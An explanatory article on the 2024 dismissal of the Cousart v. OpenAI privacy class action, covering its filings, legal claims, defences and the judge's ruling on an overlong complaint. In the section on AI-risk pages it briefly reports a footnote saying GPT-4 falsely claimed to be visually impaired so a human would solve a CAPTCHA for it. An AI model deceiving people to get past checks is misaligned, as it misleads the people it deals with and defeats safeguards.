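# The dismissal of Clarkson Law Firm's privacy suit against OpenAI and Microsoft (Cousart v. OpenAI)

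## The lawsuit and what it alleged

The plaintiffs in Cousart v. OpenAI accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its investor Microsoft of training AI on personal data without consent. Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal district court in San Francisco dismissed the suit on 24 May 2024. He wrote in a two-page order that the 204-page complaint was too long and contained irrelevant material. He gave the plaintiffs permission to correct it, but they chose not to.

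Cousart was a proposed class action, in which a few named plaintiffs asked to represent a large group that no court had yet approved. Such a case begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiffs' facts and legal claims, or counts. Defendants commonly respond with a motion to dismiss, in which they ask the judge to end the case or a claim at the start because the complaint would be legally insufficient even if every fact in it were true. A judge who grants the motion has therefore not decided who is right about the facts. The judge may also grant leave to amend, which is permission to file a corrected complaint, and Chhabria did. In a voluntary dismissal, the plaintiffs withdraw the case themselves, and if they do so "without prejudice" they may sue again. An earlier version of this lawsuit ended that way, and the two dismissals are easy to confuse.

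### Which suit is which

The California-based Clarkson Law Firm first filed the suit as P.M. v. OpenAI on 28 June 2023. Its *Class Action Complaint* (2023) lists sixteen plaintiffs by their initials. They wanted to stay anonymous because, according to their lawyers, plaintiffs in other suits against the same companies had received death threats. The plaintiffs withdrew the case on 15 September and reserved the right to refile, as Bloomberg Law reported in *First OpenAI Web-Scraping Class Action Voluntarily Dismissed* (2023).

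By then another firm had brought nearly the same lawsuit. Morgan & Morgan, a large national plaintiffs' firm, filed A.T. v. OpenAI in the same court on 5 September 2023. Its clients, A.T. and J.H., were a product engineer and a software engineer, according to *Two Engineers Bring Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI, Microsoft* (Crouse, 2023). *Lawsuit accuses AI tech companies of illegal data scraping* (2023), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called the new suit similar to Clarkson's, and the opening paragraphs of Morgan & Morgan's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) match Clarkson's almost word for word. One of its footnotes gives 27 June 2023, the day before Clarkson filed, as the date the writer last visited a web page. This second case, No. 3:23-cv-04557, became Cousart.

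The plaintiffs amended their complaint once. MLex reported the new version on 29 December 2023 in *Microsoft, OpenAI hit with amended complaint in US litigation* (2023). Law360's running page on the case, *T. et al v. OpenAI LP et al*, shows that Microsoft challenged the complaint in February 2024 and the plaintiffs defended it in March, so the December document is almost certainly the 204-page complaint that Chhabria dismissed. At some point the case name changed from initials to a surname, so at least one plaintiff had given up anonymity. Hughes (2024), in *OpenAI gets dismissal of privacy lawsuit filed by software engineers*, still described the plaintiffs as software engineers on the day they lost.

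Clarkson joined the case between these filings. The September complaint lists only Morgan & Morgan's lawyers, but by May 2024 Clarkson's managing partner, Ryan Clarkson, was speaking for the plaintiffs in the Reuters report that ciplawyer.cn (2024) reposted. The December amendment would have been the natural time to join.

The amended complaint was longer, but its central accusation was the same. The passage that MLex quoted from the December version, about private information from "hundreds of millions of internet users, including children of all ages", appears in the same words in both earlier complaints. Excluding covers and contents pages, Clarkson's June complaint ran to 151 pages, Morgan & Morgan's to 117, and the amended complaint to 204. Morgan & Morgan's was shorter than Clarkson's largely because its chapter on the parties covered fewer people (five pages rather than 17) and because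 it left out a nine-page chapter on children and four of the counts.

A.S. v. OpenAI is a separate case with different lawyers. Glancy Prongay & Murray and the Law Office of Paul C. Whalen filed it on 27 February 2024, according to the *Master list of lawsuits v. AI, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Midjourney* (2024) on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The anonymous plaintiff relied on federal wiretap and anti-hacking law, California's unfair competition statute and "an assortment of tort law claims", as the blog put it in *OpenAI sued yet again in another privacy lawsuit*. The master list marks P.M. as voluntarily dismissed but gives no outcome for A.S.

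### Two kinds of data

The lawyers in P.M. and A.T. combined two grievances that the law treats quite differently.

One allegation concerned web scraping, the automated copying of content from websites, here to build training data. The plaintiffs in P.M. alleged that OpenAI had secretly scraped 300 billion words from the internet, according to Xie and Poritz (2023), in *Creator of buzzy ChatGPT is sued for vacuuming up ‘vast amounts’*. Legal Dive noted that the proposed class included millions of people who had not used ChatGPT. The lawyers argued that people who post publicly online do so for particular purposes and keep their rights over any other use. In Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Challenges OpenAI on Privacy*, the press release for the June suit, the firm's partner Timothy Giordano argued that nobody gives up property and privacy rights "simply by going online".

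The plaintiffs' other grievance concerned what people typed into ChatGPT or products built on it, and the data surrounding that use. Verdict's *Microsoft and OpenAI sued for $3bn in privacy complaint* includes part of their list of this data, which covered chat logs, searches, login credentials, payment information, transaction records and cookies. Since the plaintiffs could hardly claim that users had agreed to nothing, they argued that the companies had gone beyond any reasonable consent and that OpenAI's disclosures about its practices were not conspicuous enough for users to notice.

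The wiretap claims, which allege that someone intercepted a communication without the required consent, belong to this second grievance. The plaintiffs brought them under the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) and the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). Wiretap laws mainly target outsiders who listen in on other people's conversations, which makes it harder to sue OpenAI over a message to ChatGPT, because OpenAI is the recipient. The lawyers therefore described three routes of interception, each with an alleged eavesdropper other than the company whose product the user had open.

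The first alleged way that data reached OpenAI was through other companies' websites and apps. Many businesses connect their services to ChatGPT through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send text to another's and get a reply. A visitor might type a question into such a site's search box while thinking only of that site. According to *A.T. v. OpenAI*, a summary of the case by the research project Knowing Machines, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI was collecting what the visitor entered.

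In the second alleged route, Microsoft intercepted what people wrote to ChatGPT. In the third, OpenAI intercepted what people wrote in Microsoft products that had ChatGPT built in. Morgan & Morgan proposed a separate class of users for each route and pleaded all three routes separately under each of the two statutes.

The interception claims do not cover the scraped text, because copying a blog post that has been on a public page for years is not an interception in any ordinary sense. The plaintiffs needed other claims for the scraping.

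### The counts

Morgan & Morgan pleaded eleven counts in the September 2023 version:

| Count | What the plaintiffs alleged |
|---|---|
| 1. ECPA | OpenAI and Microsoft intercepted users' communications by the three routes. |
| 2. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law | The companies exceeded the access that users had authorized when they collected data through ChatGPT and its plug-ins. |
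| 3. CIPA | The same three interceptions also broke California law. |
| 4. Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's law on business practices | The companies' conduct was unlawful, because it broke other laws, and also unfair. |
| 5. Negligence | The companies failed to take reasonable care in obtaining and using people's data. |
| 6. Invasion of privacy | The companies violated a right to privacy, which Clarkson's June version had located in the California constitution. |
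| 7. Intrusion upon seclusion | The companies intruded on private matters in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. |
| 8. Larceny and receipt of stolen property | Personal information is property, and the companies stole it, both for training and by tracking users. |
| 9. Conversion | The companies took control of property belonging to other people (roughly, theft as a civil claim). |
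| 10. Unjust enrichment | The companies profited from other people's data and should not keep the gain. |
| 11. New York General Business Law, section 349 | The companies deceived consumers. |

Clarkson's June complaint had fifteen counts. The four that Morgan & Morgan left out were failure to warn, two claims under Illinois consumer-protection statutes, and one under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. The last concerned the alleged collection of Illinois residents' biometric identifiers without a written policy, according to Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI*. Neither firm's counts included a copyright claim, although both firms sued over the mass copying of text and Morgan & Morgan wrote of the theft of "private and copyrighted information".

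In the September version, the eleven counts fill 39 pages. The two wiretap counts take up 19 of them, while the seven counts from negligence onward share ten. Yet most of the argument about scraping, the grievance that affected more people, depended on those seven counts and the UCL. Several of the seven also depend on treating personal information as property that can be stolen, which is hard to establish in the single page given to conversion.

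### The pages on AI risk

Both complaints open with the physicist Stephen Hawking's 2016 remark that creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilization and also the last. They then compare society to passengers on a plane and write that "over half" of the AI experts in a survey put the odds of a crash with no survivors at 10% or more. The lawyers' footnote supports a weaker claim, since it quotes a New York Times essay that gives the share as half and the outcome as human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

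Morgan & Morgan also reported that some experts rate the dangers of AI above those of the Manhattan Project, and cited the history of leaded gasoline, thalidomide, asbestos and Agent Orange in a footnote. Another footnote describes how GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots, by falsely claiming to be visually impaired. The lawyers also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They presented the remark as a sign of the defendants' open disregard for catastrophe, though Altman made it in June 2015, some months before OpenAI existed.

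All of that comes from the introduction. A full chapter, "Risks from Unchecked AI Proliferation", comes later. In the September 2023 version's table of contents, it starts on page 30 and the next chapter starts on page 50, so it takes up 20 of 117 pages, or 17%. It has about five pages on the existential threat, four on privacy violations, four on misinformation, targeted attacks, sex crimes and bias, three on malware, one on autonomous weapons and three on the good that AI might do. The privacy pages plainly belong in a privacy suit, and without them the share drops to 14%. Adding the seven-page introduction to the whole chapter raises it to 23%. In Clarkson's June version, the chapter took up 19 of 151 pages, or 13%. The proportions may be different in the 204-page complaint that Chhabria read, which was a separate document.

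Some of the chapter on AI's risks could have been relevant to the June suit, which included a count for failure to warn, a claim about a product's dangers. Clarkson also tied the risks to consent in its press release, arguing that people who posted things online had not agreed to help build autonomous weapons or an AI that works against human interests. But Morgan & Morgan dropped the failure-to-warn count and kept the chapter, making it a page longer. A court can decide whether Microsoft intercepted someone's chat messages without deciding whether AI could cause human extinction.

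### What the plaintiffs wanted

In the June suit, Clarkson Law Firm mainly asked for an immediate injunction and money. The injunction, a court order, would temporarily freeze further commercial use of the technology until "reasonable guardrails" were in place. The money would take the form of "data dividends" for every person whose information had gone into OpenAI's language models. The firm said in the headline of its press release that the suit was meant to protect privacy and property rights and to "Prevent Existential Risks".

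The sum in Verdict's headline was $3 billion, or $15 per person even with 200 million people, the low end of the "hundreds of millions" in the complaint. The freeze was a much bigger demand, because it would have had a single federal judge halt the commercial use of ChatGPT over a dispute about data until someone had settled what counts as a reasonable guardrail.

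## What OpenAI and Microsoft argued, and how the plaintiffs replied

OpenAI and Microsoft both asked Chhabria to dismiss the suit. By early December 2023, they had argued that the plaintiffs failed to identify misuse of specific personal information, according to Global Data Review's *OpenAI and Microsoft fight back against data scraping claims* (2023). The plaintiffs then filed their longer complaint, and the companies repeated the argument against it in early 2024. Law360 reported Microsoft's motion to dismiss on 9 February and the plaintiffs' opposition on 8 March. Both companies had filed reply briefs by 2 April.

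A search found neither the briefs nor their docket numbers. Reporters quoted a good deal of Microsoft's motion and one long passage of the plaintiffs' response to OpenAI, but hardly any of OpenAI's own wording. For most of the individual claims, it is therefore possible to say which defences were legally available, but not whether either company used them.

### Whose data, and what harm?

Microsoft mainly objected that the plaintiffs had sued over things that might have happened to other people. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft says AI data privacy lawsuit 'devotes 198 pages to doomsday hyperbole'*, Microsoft's lawyers wrote that the plaintiffs had not said which of their private information Microsoft improperly collected or used, or what harm any of them had individually suffered. Microsoft argued that the plaintiffs could not rely on "the hypothetical experiences of others"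 and that this was reason enough to dismiss every claim. West (2024) reported in *Microsoft Says Plaintiffs Show No Harm In Overbroad AI Suit* that Microsoft also called the accusations too broad and unexplained for the case to proceed. OpenAI took a similar position in its own motion, according to PC Gamer.

The phrase in PC Gamer's headline is Microsoft's. Its lawyers wrote that the complaint "devotes 198 pages to doomsday hyperbole about AI as a threat to civilization". That would be nearly all of a 204-page document, and the September 2023 version gave the subject a quarter of its pages at most, so Microsoft was exaggerating as well. (It accused The New York Times of "doomsday futurology" in a copyright case at about the same time.)

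Microsoft's more serious point, about the missing personal details, looks fair judging by the September complaint. Morgan & Morgan wrote that A.T. had accounts on Twitter, Reddit, TikTok, Snapchat, Yelp and LinkedIn, and had posted family photos, political views and answers to technical questions. They wrote much the same about J.H., except that he took his photos down in December 2022. The lawyers did not identify any post that OpenAI had copied. They wrote that both men used ChatGPT, but when introducing them did not indicate what either had typed into it. The worry they attributed to both men, in identical words, was that AI might one day make software engineers obsolete, which concerns jobs more than privacy. But Microsoft was answering the later complaint, which had thirteen plaintiffs by PC Gamer's count, and some of them may have been more specific.

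Nobody outside OpenAI can look through its training data, but the plaintiffs could have been more specific about which of their data was involved. OpenAI used Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, to train GPT-3, and anyone can search the archive's index by web address. Users can also look up their own chats.

The missing details mattered first for standing, the requirement that a plaintiff in federal court show that the defendant caused them a concrete injury. Federal judges presume that they lack power to hear a case unless the plaintiffs establish otherwise, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington explained when it granted Microsoft's motion to dismiss in *Saeedy et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2023). The named plaintiffs in a proposed class action must have been injured themselves, however large the class. A breach of a statute does not automatically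 count as an injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that more than 6,000 people could not sue over misleading alerts in their credit files, because the company had never sent those files to anyone.

Privacy plaintiffs do not have to show that they lost money, though. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Chhabria's, found that plaintiffs in a case about Facebook's tracking of logged-out users had adequately alleged a concrete injury, according to a court summary that Facebook (2020) filed with the Supreme Court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found standing in *James v. Walt Disney Company* (2023), where visitors to a sports website objected to third-party software that captured their data. The plaintiffs in Cousart therefore had a respectable theory of injury, but they had difficulty showing that the injury had happened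 to them.

The plaintiffs replied that their complaint explained the basis for their allegations clearly and in detail, according to Law360's *Consumers Fight Dismissal Bids In Microsoft And OpenAI Suit*. Details about OpenAI's general conduct, however, would not necessarily answer Microsoft's question.

The same gap weakened the individual claims. A wiretap claim needs a particular communication, an intrusion claim needs a private matter, and a theft claim needs an identifiable piece of property. The CFAA and the UCL both require a loss.

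### The wiretap and hacking claims

To illustrate the legal tests, suppose a plaintiff wrote about her divorce on a public web forum in 2015 and OpenAI later scraped the post. Suppose also that in 2023 she typed a question into ChatGPT about a lump in her breast.

To have a claim under the ECPA, she would have to show that someone intentionally used a device to acquire the contents of her message in transit. A claim over the forum post fails because the post was not in transit and because the statute expressly permits people to intercept communications that are readily accessible to the general public.

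Her health question was private, but she sent it to OpenAI. The ECPA generally allows a party to a conversation to record it, and allows an outsider to do so with one party's consent, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California considered this "party exception" first when it took up the wiretap claims in *Price v. Carnival Corporation* (2024). CIPA requires outsiders to get everyone's consent, but California law also does not treat a party to a conversation as eavesdropping on it. If OpenAI was the only recipient, more detail about the message would not help her.

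The plaintiffs had tried to avoid this problem by naming Microsoft as the eavesdropper on messages typed directly into ChatGPT. Morgan & Morgan stressed in the September complaint that Microsoft supplied OpenAI's cloud computing and had exclusive access to its code. Neither fact shows that Microsoft read anybody's messages. The invented plaintiff would need some reason to think that Microsoft had acquired her question for itself, rather than just renting out the servers that carried it.

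Her claim would be stronger if she had typed the question into a hospital's website and the hospital had passed it to OpenAI without telling her. Morgan & Morgan alleged something similar, naming the patient portal MyChart as one source of health information. The hospital's consent would normally be enough under the ECPA, but under CIPA her consent would be needed too. The Disney ruling would help her, because the judge found it plausible that the website's owner had intended the embedded software to intercept visitors' communications.

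OpenAI could still have argued that its software was the hospital website's own tool, like a tape recorder. Some federal judges in California treat a vendor's software this way unless the vendor can use the data for its own purposes, such as training a model. But OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would no longer train on data from its API unless the business customer agreed, so the outcome could depend on the date of her question and the hospital's settings.

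The CFAA claim was weaker. The statute makes it illegal to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. A private plaintiff usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, mainly from responding to the intrusion or from interrupted service. According to Knowing Machines' summary, the plaintiffs argued that OpenAI effectively hacked users' access to platforms by collecting their data, especially their metadata.

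The Supreme Court had made that theory difficult in Van Buren v. United States (2021). It held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they were entitled to obtain. The invented plaintiff sent her question to OpenAI on purpose. If OpenAI then trained on it against her wishes, that looks like misuse, and it is hard to see how it cost her $5,000 in repairs.

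A CFAA claim based on scraping would have been no easier to make. In hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (2022), the Ninth Circuit thought that copying data from public web pages was likely not access "without authorization". This may be why Morgan & Morgan based the count on users' data rather than scraping.

### Consent and public pages

Consent was a possible defence to both the wiretap claims and the privacy torts. Courts generally enforce online terms if users had reasonable notice of them and did something to accept them, such as clicking a button. Even then, users consent only to what the company has disclosed. OpenAI's June 2023 privacy policy told users that the company might train its models on what they typed. Morgan & Morgan called such disclosures inconspicuous and argued in September that the companies' use of data went far beyond industry standards and their own representations. To settle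 that dispute, a judge would need the actual sign-up screen and policy, and the date the plaintiff joined.

Someone who wrote a forum post, by contrast, may never have agreed to anything with OpenAI. The plaintiffs made this point in the part of their opposition that PC Gamer quotes. They wrote that OpenAI "gave no notice to the world" that it was harvesting what people shared online, and that in OpenAI's view everybody's use of the internet had been "a gratuitous donation to OpenAI". This is a good answer to the claim that people consented to scraping. But the same passage goes on to discuss lost jobs, the concentration of wealth and child pornography, which lends some support to Microsoft's complaint about the plaintiffs' style.

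OpenAI has since argued in another wiretap case that the plaintiff consented by using ChatGPT, Facebook and Google, whose terms and policies disclose their data practices, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026).

A lack of consent does not make a public page private. In California, intrusion upon seclusion requires an intentional and highly offensive intrusion on something in which the plaintiff had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The constitutional claim similarly requires a serious invasion of a protected privacy interest. The claim over the divorce post probably fails because the author let any stranger read it. J.H.'s deleted photos make little difference. Training data for the first version of ChatGPT ended in 2021, so if OpenAI copied the photos for it, they were still online at the time.

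The plaintiffs' best response was about the quantity of data. Morgan & Morgan argued that the companies could combine a person's old comments with recent chats and have enough to build a "digital clone" that could imitate the person's voice and predict their next move. Collecting fifteen years of someone's scattered remarks is arguably different from reading one of them. But to use this argument in court, a plaintiff would have to allege that OpenAI had actually assembled such a record about them. Training a language model mixes text from millions of people and doesn't require a file on each author.

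The health question supports the strongest privacy claim in the example. OpenAI might say that the user chose to send it. Plaid, which connects people's bank accounts to apps, had similarly argued that its users had no reasonable expectation of privacy because they chose to link their accounts. The judge in that case dismissed the federal claims but let the invasion of privacy claim continue, according to the law firm Proskauer. People can hand over information for one purpose and still reasonably expect the recipient not to use it for another. The claim against OpenAI would be stronger if ChatGPT had repeated the question to somebody else.

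### Is personal data property?

The plaintiffs based their larceny count on section 496 of the California Penal Code, which forbids receiving stolen property and lets an injured person sue for three times their damages. To prove conversion, a plaintiff must show that they owned something or had a right to possess it, and that the defendant wrongly took control of it and caused damage.

The Ninth Circuit has accepted that property need not be physical. In Kremen v. Cohen (2003), a dispute over the domain name sex.com, it asked whether the interest was precisely defined, whether someone could possess or control it exclusively, and whether the owner had a legitimate claim to that exclusivity. A domain name easily passes this test because only one person can register it at a time, but the divorce post does not, because its author, OpenAI and everyone who has read the forum can all have it at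 once.

She may own the copyright in her words, but the plaintiffs had not brought a copyright claim, and federal copyright law overrides many state-law claims that are really about copying. Her claim to exclusivity is stronger for the health question, since only she and OpenAI have it. But she sent it voluntarily, so it is still awkward to call it stolen.

The Facebook tracking case gave the plaintiffs some support here, because the Ninth Circuit accepted that California law lets people claim profits unjustly earned from their data even if they lost nothing themselves. That helps with standing and unjust enrichment, but the court did not rule that personal information can be stolen.

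### Negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition

In their reply briefs, both companies argued that the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of the laws underlying their UCL claim, or the injury that this and other claims require, according to Mealey's *Microsoft, ChatGPT Say Class Suit's UCL, Privacy Claims Over ChatGPT Training Fail* (2024). The "unlawful" part of the UCL claim would fail if the wiretap, hacking and other claims behind it all failed, but the "unfair" part could survive without them. Both parts require a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. If the hypothetical plaintiff used the free version of ChatGPT, she paid nothing and would again have to argue that her data was property.

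The companies also told Chhabria that it would be unprecedented to hold them liable for training AI on what hundreds of millions of Americans had posted online. That was true but proved little, because hardly anyone had trained AI at that scale before.

Negligence requires a legal duty of care, a breach of it, and resulting harm. The duty is the obvious difficulty here. A company that stores people's medical records has to protect them, but it is less clear what care OpenAI owed to a stranger whose public post it copied. For unjust enrichment, the plaintiffs had to show that the companies benefited at the plaintiffs' expense and that keeping the benefit would be unjust. OpenAI benefited from its training data as a whole, but a single post about a divorce is worth very little to it. The plaintiffs were therefore better off arguing about everyone's data together, which again raised the problem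 of showing individual injury.

While the parties were still filing briefs, a ruling in the same court made these claims look riskier. On 12 February 2024, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed negligence and unjust enrichment claims in authors' copyright suits against OpenAI, according to Akin Gump's *More Allegations Against OpenAI Dismissed* (2024). She also dismissed the claims of unlawful and fraudulent competition but let the unfair competition claim proceed. Her ruling was not in a privacy case, and Chhabria did not have to follow it.

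### What a better complaint could have fixed

*Russo v. Microsoft Corporation* (2021), from the same district court, explains that a judge can dismiss a claim either because no valid legal theory supports it or because the plaintiffs allege too few facts to support a valid theory. Microsoft mainly objected that the plaintiffs had alleged too few facts. They could have answered much of this objection by identifying particular posts and chats, with dates, and the website or Microsoft product through which each message passed. More facts could also have helped them on consent, and on whether a business customer had allowed OpenAI to train on its visitors' messages.

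Better drafting could not have fixed the wiretap claims, because scraping a public page is not wiretapping and OpenAI could not eavesdrop on messages addressed only to itself. The property claims and most of the CFAA claim had similar legal problems. The objection that public posts are not private depends partly on facts, since a plaintiff could show that a forum was open only to members or that OpenAI had bypassed a login page. For an ordinary public post, the objection is close to a question of law.

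The strongest version of the case was therefore a narrow claim that someone had typed a sensitive message into another company's website without knowing it would go to OpenAI. A lawyer could set that out in a few pages. The plaintiff would have to describe the message in a public court document, which is unpleasant for someone suing over their privacy, though judges sometimes let plaintiffs use initials and file exhibits under seal.

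## The two-page ruling and the end of the case

Chhabria granted both companies' motions to dismiss on 24 May 2024 because he objected to how the plaintiffs' lawyers had written the complaint, not because he agreed with the companies about wiretapping, consent or stolen property.

### What Chhabria wrote

Chhabria wrote that the complaint was "not only excessive in length" but so full of "unnecessary and distracting allegations" that it was "nearly impossible" to work out whether the legal claims were adequate. The fullest quotations from the order are in Brittain's (2024) Reuters article, *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*.

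One of his examples was "three-plus pages discussing copyright concerns" in a suit with no copyright claim. Those pages are a good example of irrelevant material because they could only support a claim the plaintiffs had not brought. They made up less than 2% of the 204-page complaint, so it would still have been long without them.

Chhabria also objected to "rhetoric and policy grievances" that he considered unsuitable for federal courts to resolve. These included a comparison between the risks of AI and those of nuclear weapons, according to *Lawsuits Against Web Scraping to Train AI*, a commentary by Gatto (2024), a lawyer at the firm Sheppard Mullin. Chhabria accepted that AI "may well give rise to grave concerns for society", but reminded the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". He does not call those concerns exaggerated or use Microsoft's phrase "doomsday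 hyperbole" in any of the published quotations.

He then gave the plaintiffs leave to amend, but warned that he would dismiss the next version with prejudice if general policy concerns still got in the way of the legal claims. That would stop the plaintiffs from bringing those claims again. He also warned that he doubted the plaintiffs or their lawyers were fit to represent a class.

### How long is too long?

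Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a complaint to contain "a short and plain statement of the claim" and each allegation to be "simple, concise, and direct". The Ninth Circuit (2016) quoted both phrases when it upheld a dismissal under the rule. A defendant must be able to understand the accusation, and a judge must be able to check whether the alleged facts would support it. The rule has no page limit. Until 2015, the federal rules included sample complaints, and the one for a car accident was a few sentences long.

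Lawyers have a reason to write more than that, because since two Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009, a plaintiff has had to allege enough facts to make a claim plausible, and omitting a necessary fact can get the claim dismissed. But extra pages help only if they contain the right facts. Microsoft thought the complaint was too long, but its main objection had been that the plaintiffs did not say what it had done with their own data.

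The published quotations don't show which cases Chhabria relied on, if any. The leading Ninth Circuit decision in favour of such dismissals is McHenry v. Renne (1996). The plaintiffs had set out their claims in two sentences that ran to 30 lines, without explaining which of the 20 defendants was liable for which claim. The judge told them to be clear and concise, but they filed a longer complaint. The judge then gave them one last chance and advised them to edit or remove their 26-page introduction. (Morgan & Morgan's introduction and AI-risk chapter came to 27 pages in the September 2023 version of the Cousart complaint.) The Ninth Circuit upheld the final dismissal and called the complaint "argumentative, prolix, replete with redundancy, and largely irrelevant".

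The Ninth Circuit (2021) reached the same result in a suit over a foreclosed house. The owners' second amended complaint had more than 90 pages of text and 540 pages of exhibits, and the court found it so disorganised that a reader could not tell who the owners were suing, or for what.

The plaintiffs' best precedent was *Hearns v. San Bernardino Police Department* (2008), the later Ninth Circuit case that summarised McHenry. Kimberlyn Hearns, a Black police officer, alleged race discrimination and retaliation in an 81-page complaint with 17 claims. The trial judge dismissed it under Rule 8 and gave him leave to amend. His lawyer cut the complaint to 68 pages, mostly by narrowing the margins, and the judge dismissed the case with prejudice.

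The Ninth Circuit reversed, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. The majority agreed that Hearns had included too much detail, but found the complaint coherent and the background relevant to his claims. They wrote that no Ninth Circuit decision had treated excessive length alone as a violation of Rule 8. They also concluded that even the first dismissal was a mistake, so Chhabria's offer of leave to amend would not have been enough to prevent a reversal of his own order on appeal.

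Judging by the September version, the Cousart plaintiffs could have made a decent argument from Hearns. Their lawyers had provided a table of contents and separate, numbered counts, and for the wiretap counts they had explained what each company allegedly intercepted. The companies had also responded to the claims, which suggests that the claims were somewhat easier to find than Chhabria made them sound.

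The two cases differ mainly in relevance. In Hearns, the police department did not try to identify particular immaterial passages. Chhabria did, and the passages about nuclear weapons are hard to connect to the interception of chat messages. Still, the introduction and AI-risk chapter made up less than a quarter of the September version, too small a share to make it "largely irrelevant".

An appeals court would have asked only whether Chhabria abused his discretion, and it probably would have upheld him. He did have the gentler option of ignoring the irrelevant pages and ruling on the rest. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, has recommended ignoring surplus material in complaints that are "windy but understandable", in a decision that the Hearns majority quoted. But the same court has more sympathy for busy judges than the Ninth Circuit showed in Hearns. It held that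 judges may dismiss a complaint so long that it unfairly takes their attention from other people's cases, in a passage quoted by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *Hauser v Slagter*. It made allowance for complaints that are long because they contain many distinct charges. The Cousart complaint did contain many charges, but they do not explain its pages on copyright.

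### The warning about the class

Chhabria wrote that even if the plaintiffs later stated a valid claim, it was "unlikely that they or their counsel can be trusted" to represent absent class members adequately and responsibly. Absent class members are those who take no part in the case. In a suit for money they can usually opt out, but most don't, and the result binds those who stay in. Rule 23, the federal rule on class actions, therefore allows a judge to certify a class only if its representatives will fairly and adequately protect everyone's interests. The lawyers must meet a similar standard, and the judge considers their work on the claims and their knowledge of the law.

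This was potentially a bigger threat than the dismissal. Without a certified class, a suit brought for hundreds of millions of internet users would have been reduced to the named plaintiffs' individual claims.

Chhabria only gave a warning because nobody had yet asked him to certify a class. Judges usually decide on certification after the parties have gathered evidence, but they can do so earlier. In Bush v. HDMA, a federal judge in Alabama found in July 2025, based on the complaint alone, that a proposed class action failed the requirements of Rule 23, including adequate representation. The plaintiff had argued that the judge needed an evidentiary record first, according to Duane Morris' *No Right To Bear Arms In Class Action Complaint* (2025).

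The warning seems fair as a criticism of the lawyers. The complaint was their main work for the class, and Chhabria thought it was so bad that he could not rule on it. The warning is harsher on the plaintiffs. Class representatives are supposed to monitor their lawyers, but it is a lot to expect two software engineers to overrule two law firms on what belongs in a complaint.

A possible conflict of interest was arguably a better reason to doubt the plaintiffs, though it does not appear in the published quotations. Class representatives must not have interests that conflict with those of the class. In the June 2023 suit, Clarkson asked for a freeze on commercial use of the technology on behalf of a class that included ChatGPT users, many of whom presumably wanted to keep using it. If the amended complaint contained the same demand, some class members could reasonably have objected to the plaintiffs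 representing them.

### Could AI risk have been relevant?

The plaintiffs had more reason to discuss AI risk than the town hall remark suggests, because several of their claims involve questions of policy.

Negligence is the best example. California judges decide whether one person owes another a duty of care by weighing factors from the state supreme court's decision in Rowland v. Christian (1968). These include the foreseeability of harm, the moral blame attached to the defendant's conduct, and the policy of preventing future harm. A lawyer who wants a court to recognise a new duty for AI developers therefore has good reason to describe what might happen without one.

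The UCL claim also left some room for these arguments. Under one test California courts use for an "unfair" business practice, the judge weighs the practice's usefulness against the harm to its victims. That test could partly explain why Morgan & Morgan's complaint against an AI company includes pages on the good that AI might do.

The plaintiffs' request for an injunction gave them a third reason. A federal judge considers the public interest before granting an injunction. The plaintiffs would have struggled to ask for a freeze until "reasonable guardrails" were in place without explaining what the guardrails were meant to prevent.

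But all of these tests also require harm to the plaintiffs. The Rowland factors include how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury and how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to the injury. The UCL also requires an injury, as the companies had pointed out in their reply briefs. To seek an injunction, plaintiffs must themselves face a real and immediate threat. According to the litigation lawyer Wen (2026), a federal judge in California applied this requirement in July 2026 to users who objected to Google's Gemini features in Gmail, and found that they could remove the risk by turning the features off.

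The plaintiffs were suing over the taking of data, which has only a weak connection to the risk of human extinction, even though extinction would injure them too. If OpenAI had paid for every word in its training data and obtained written consent from every author, the resulting model would be just as useful for designing malware or autonomous weapons. The plaintiffs could answer that OpenAI would not have built ChatGPT so quickly without scraping. That may well be true, but it would not show that OpenAI had taken anything from A.T. or J.H., and it would support an order about data better than a freeze on the product.

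Some discussion of AI's risks was defensible, but a page or two would have been enough. Plaintiffs do not have to prove anything in a complaint, so the survey of AI experts and the history of thalidomide could have waited until they asked the judge for an injunction.

OpenAI went further than Chhabria when an attorney in Hawaii later sued the company over an "imminent and potentially irreversible" risk to the state's residents. OpenAI replied that the political question doctrine, under which courts leave certain decisions to the elected branches, barred the suit. It argued that the doctrine covers claims based on "general policy grievances", according to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). The wording is close to Chhabria's, but he was explaining what did not belong in a privacy complaint. Nothing reported from his order would stop someone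 injured by an AI product from suing over that injury.

### What he left undecided

Chhabria could not tell whether the claims were adequate, so he did not decide whether it is unlawful to scrape personal data or to train AI on it. The reports of the order also contain no ruling on standing, on whether ChatGPT's users had consented, or on whether personal information can be stolen. A federal judge must normally confirm standing before ruling on the merits, but sending a complaint back for rewriting is not a ruling on the merits.

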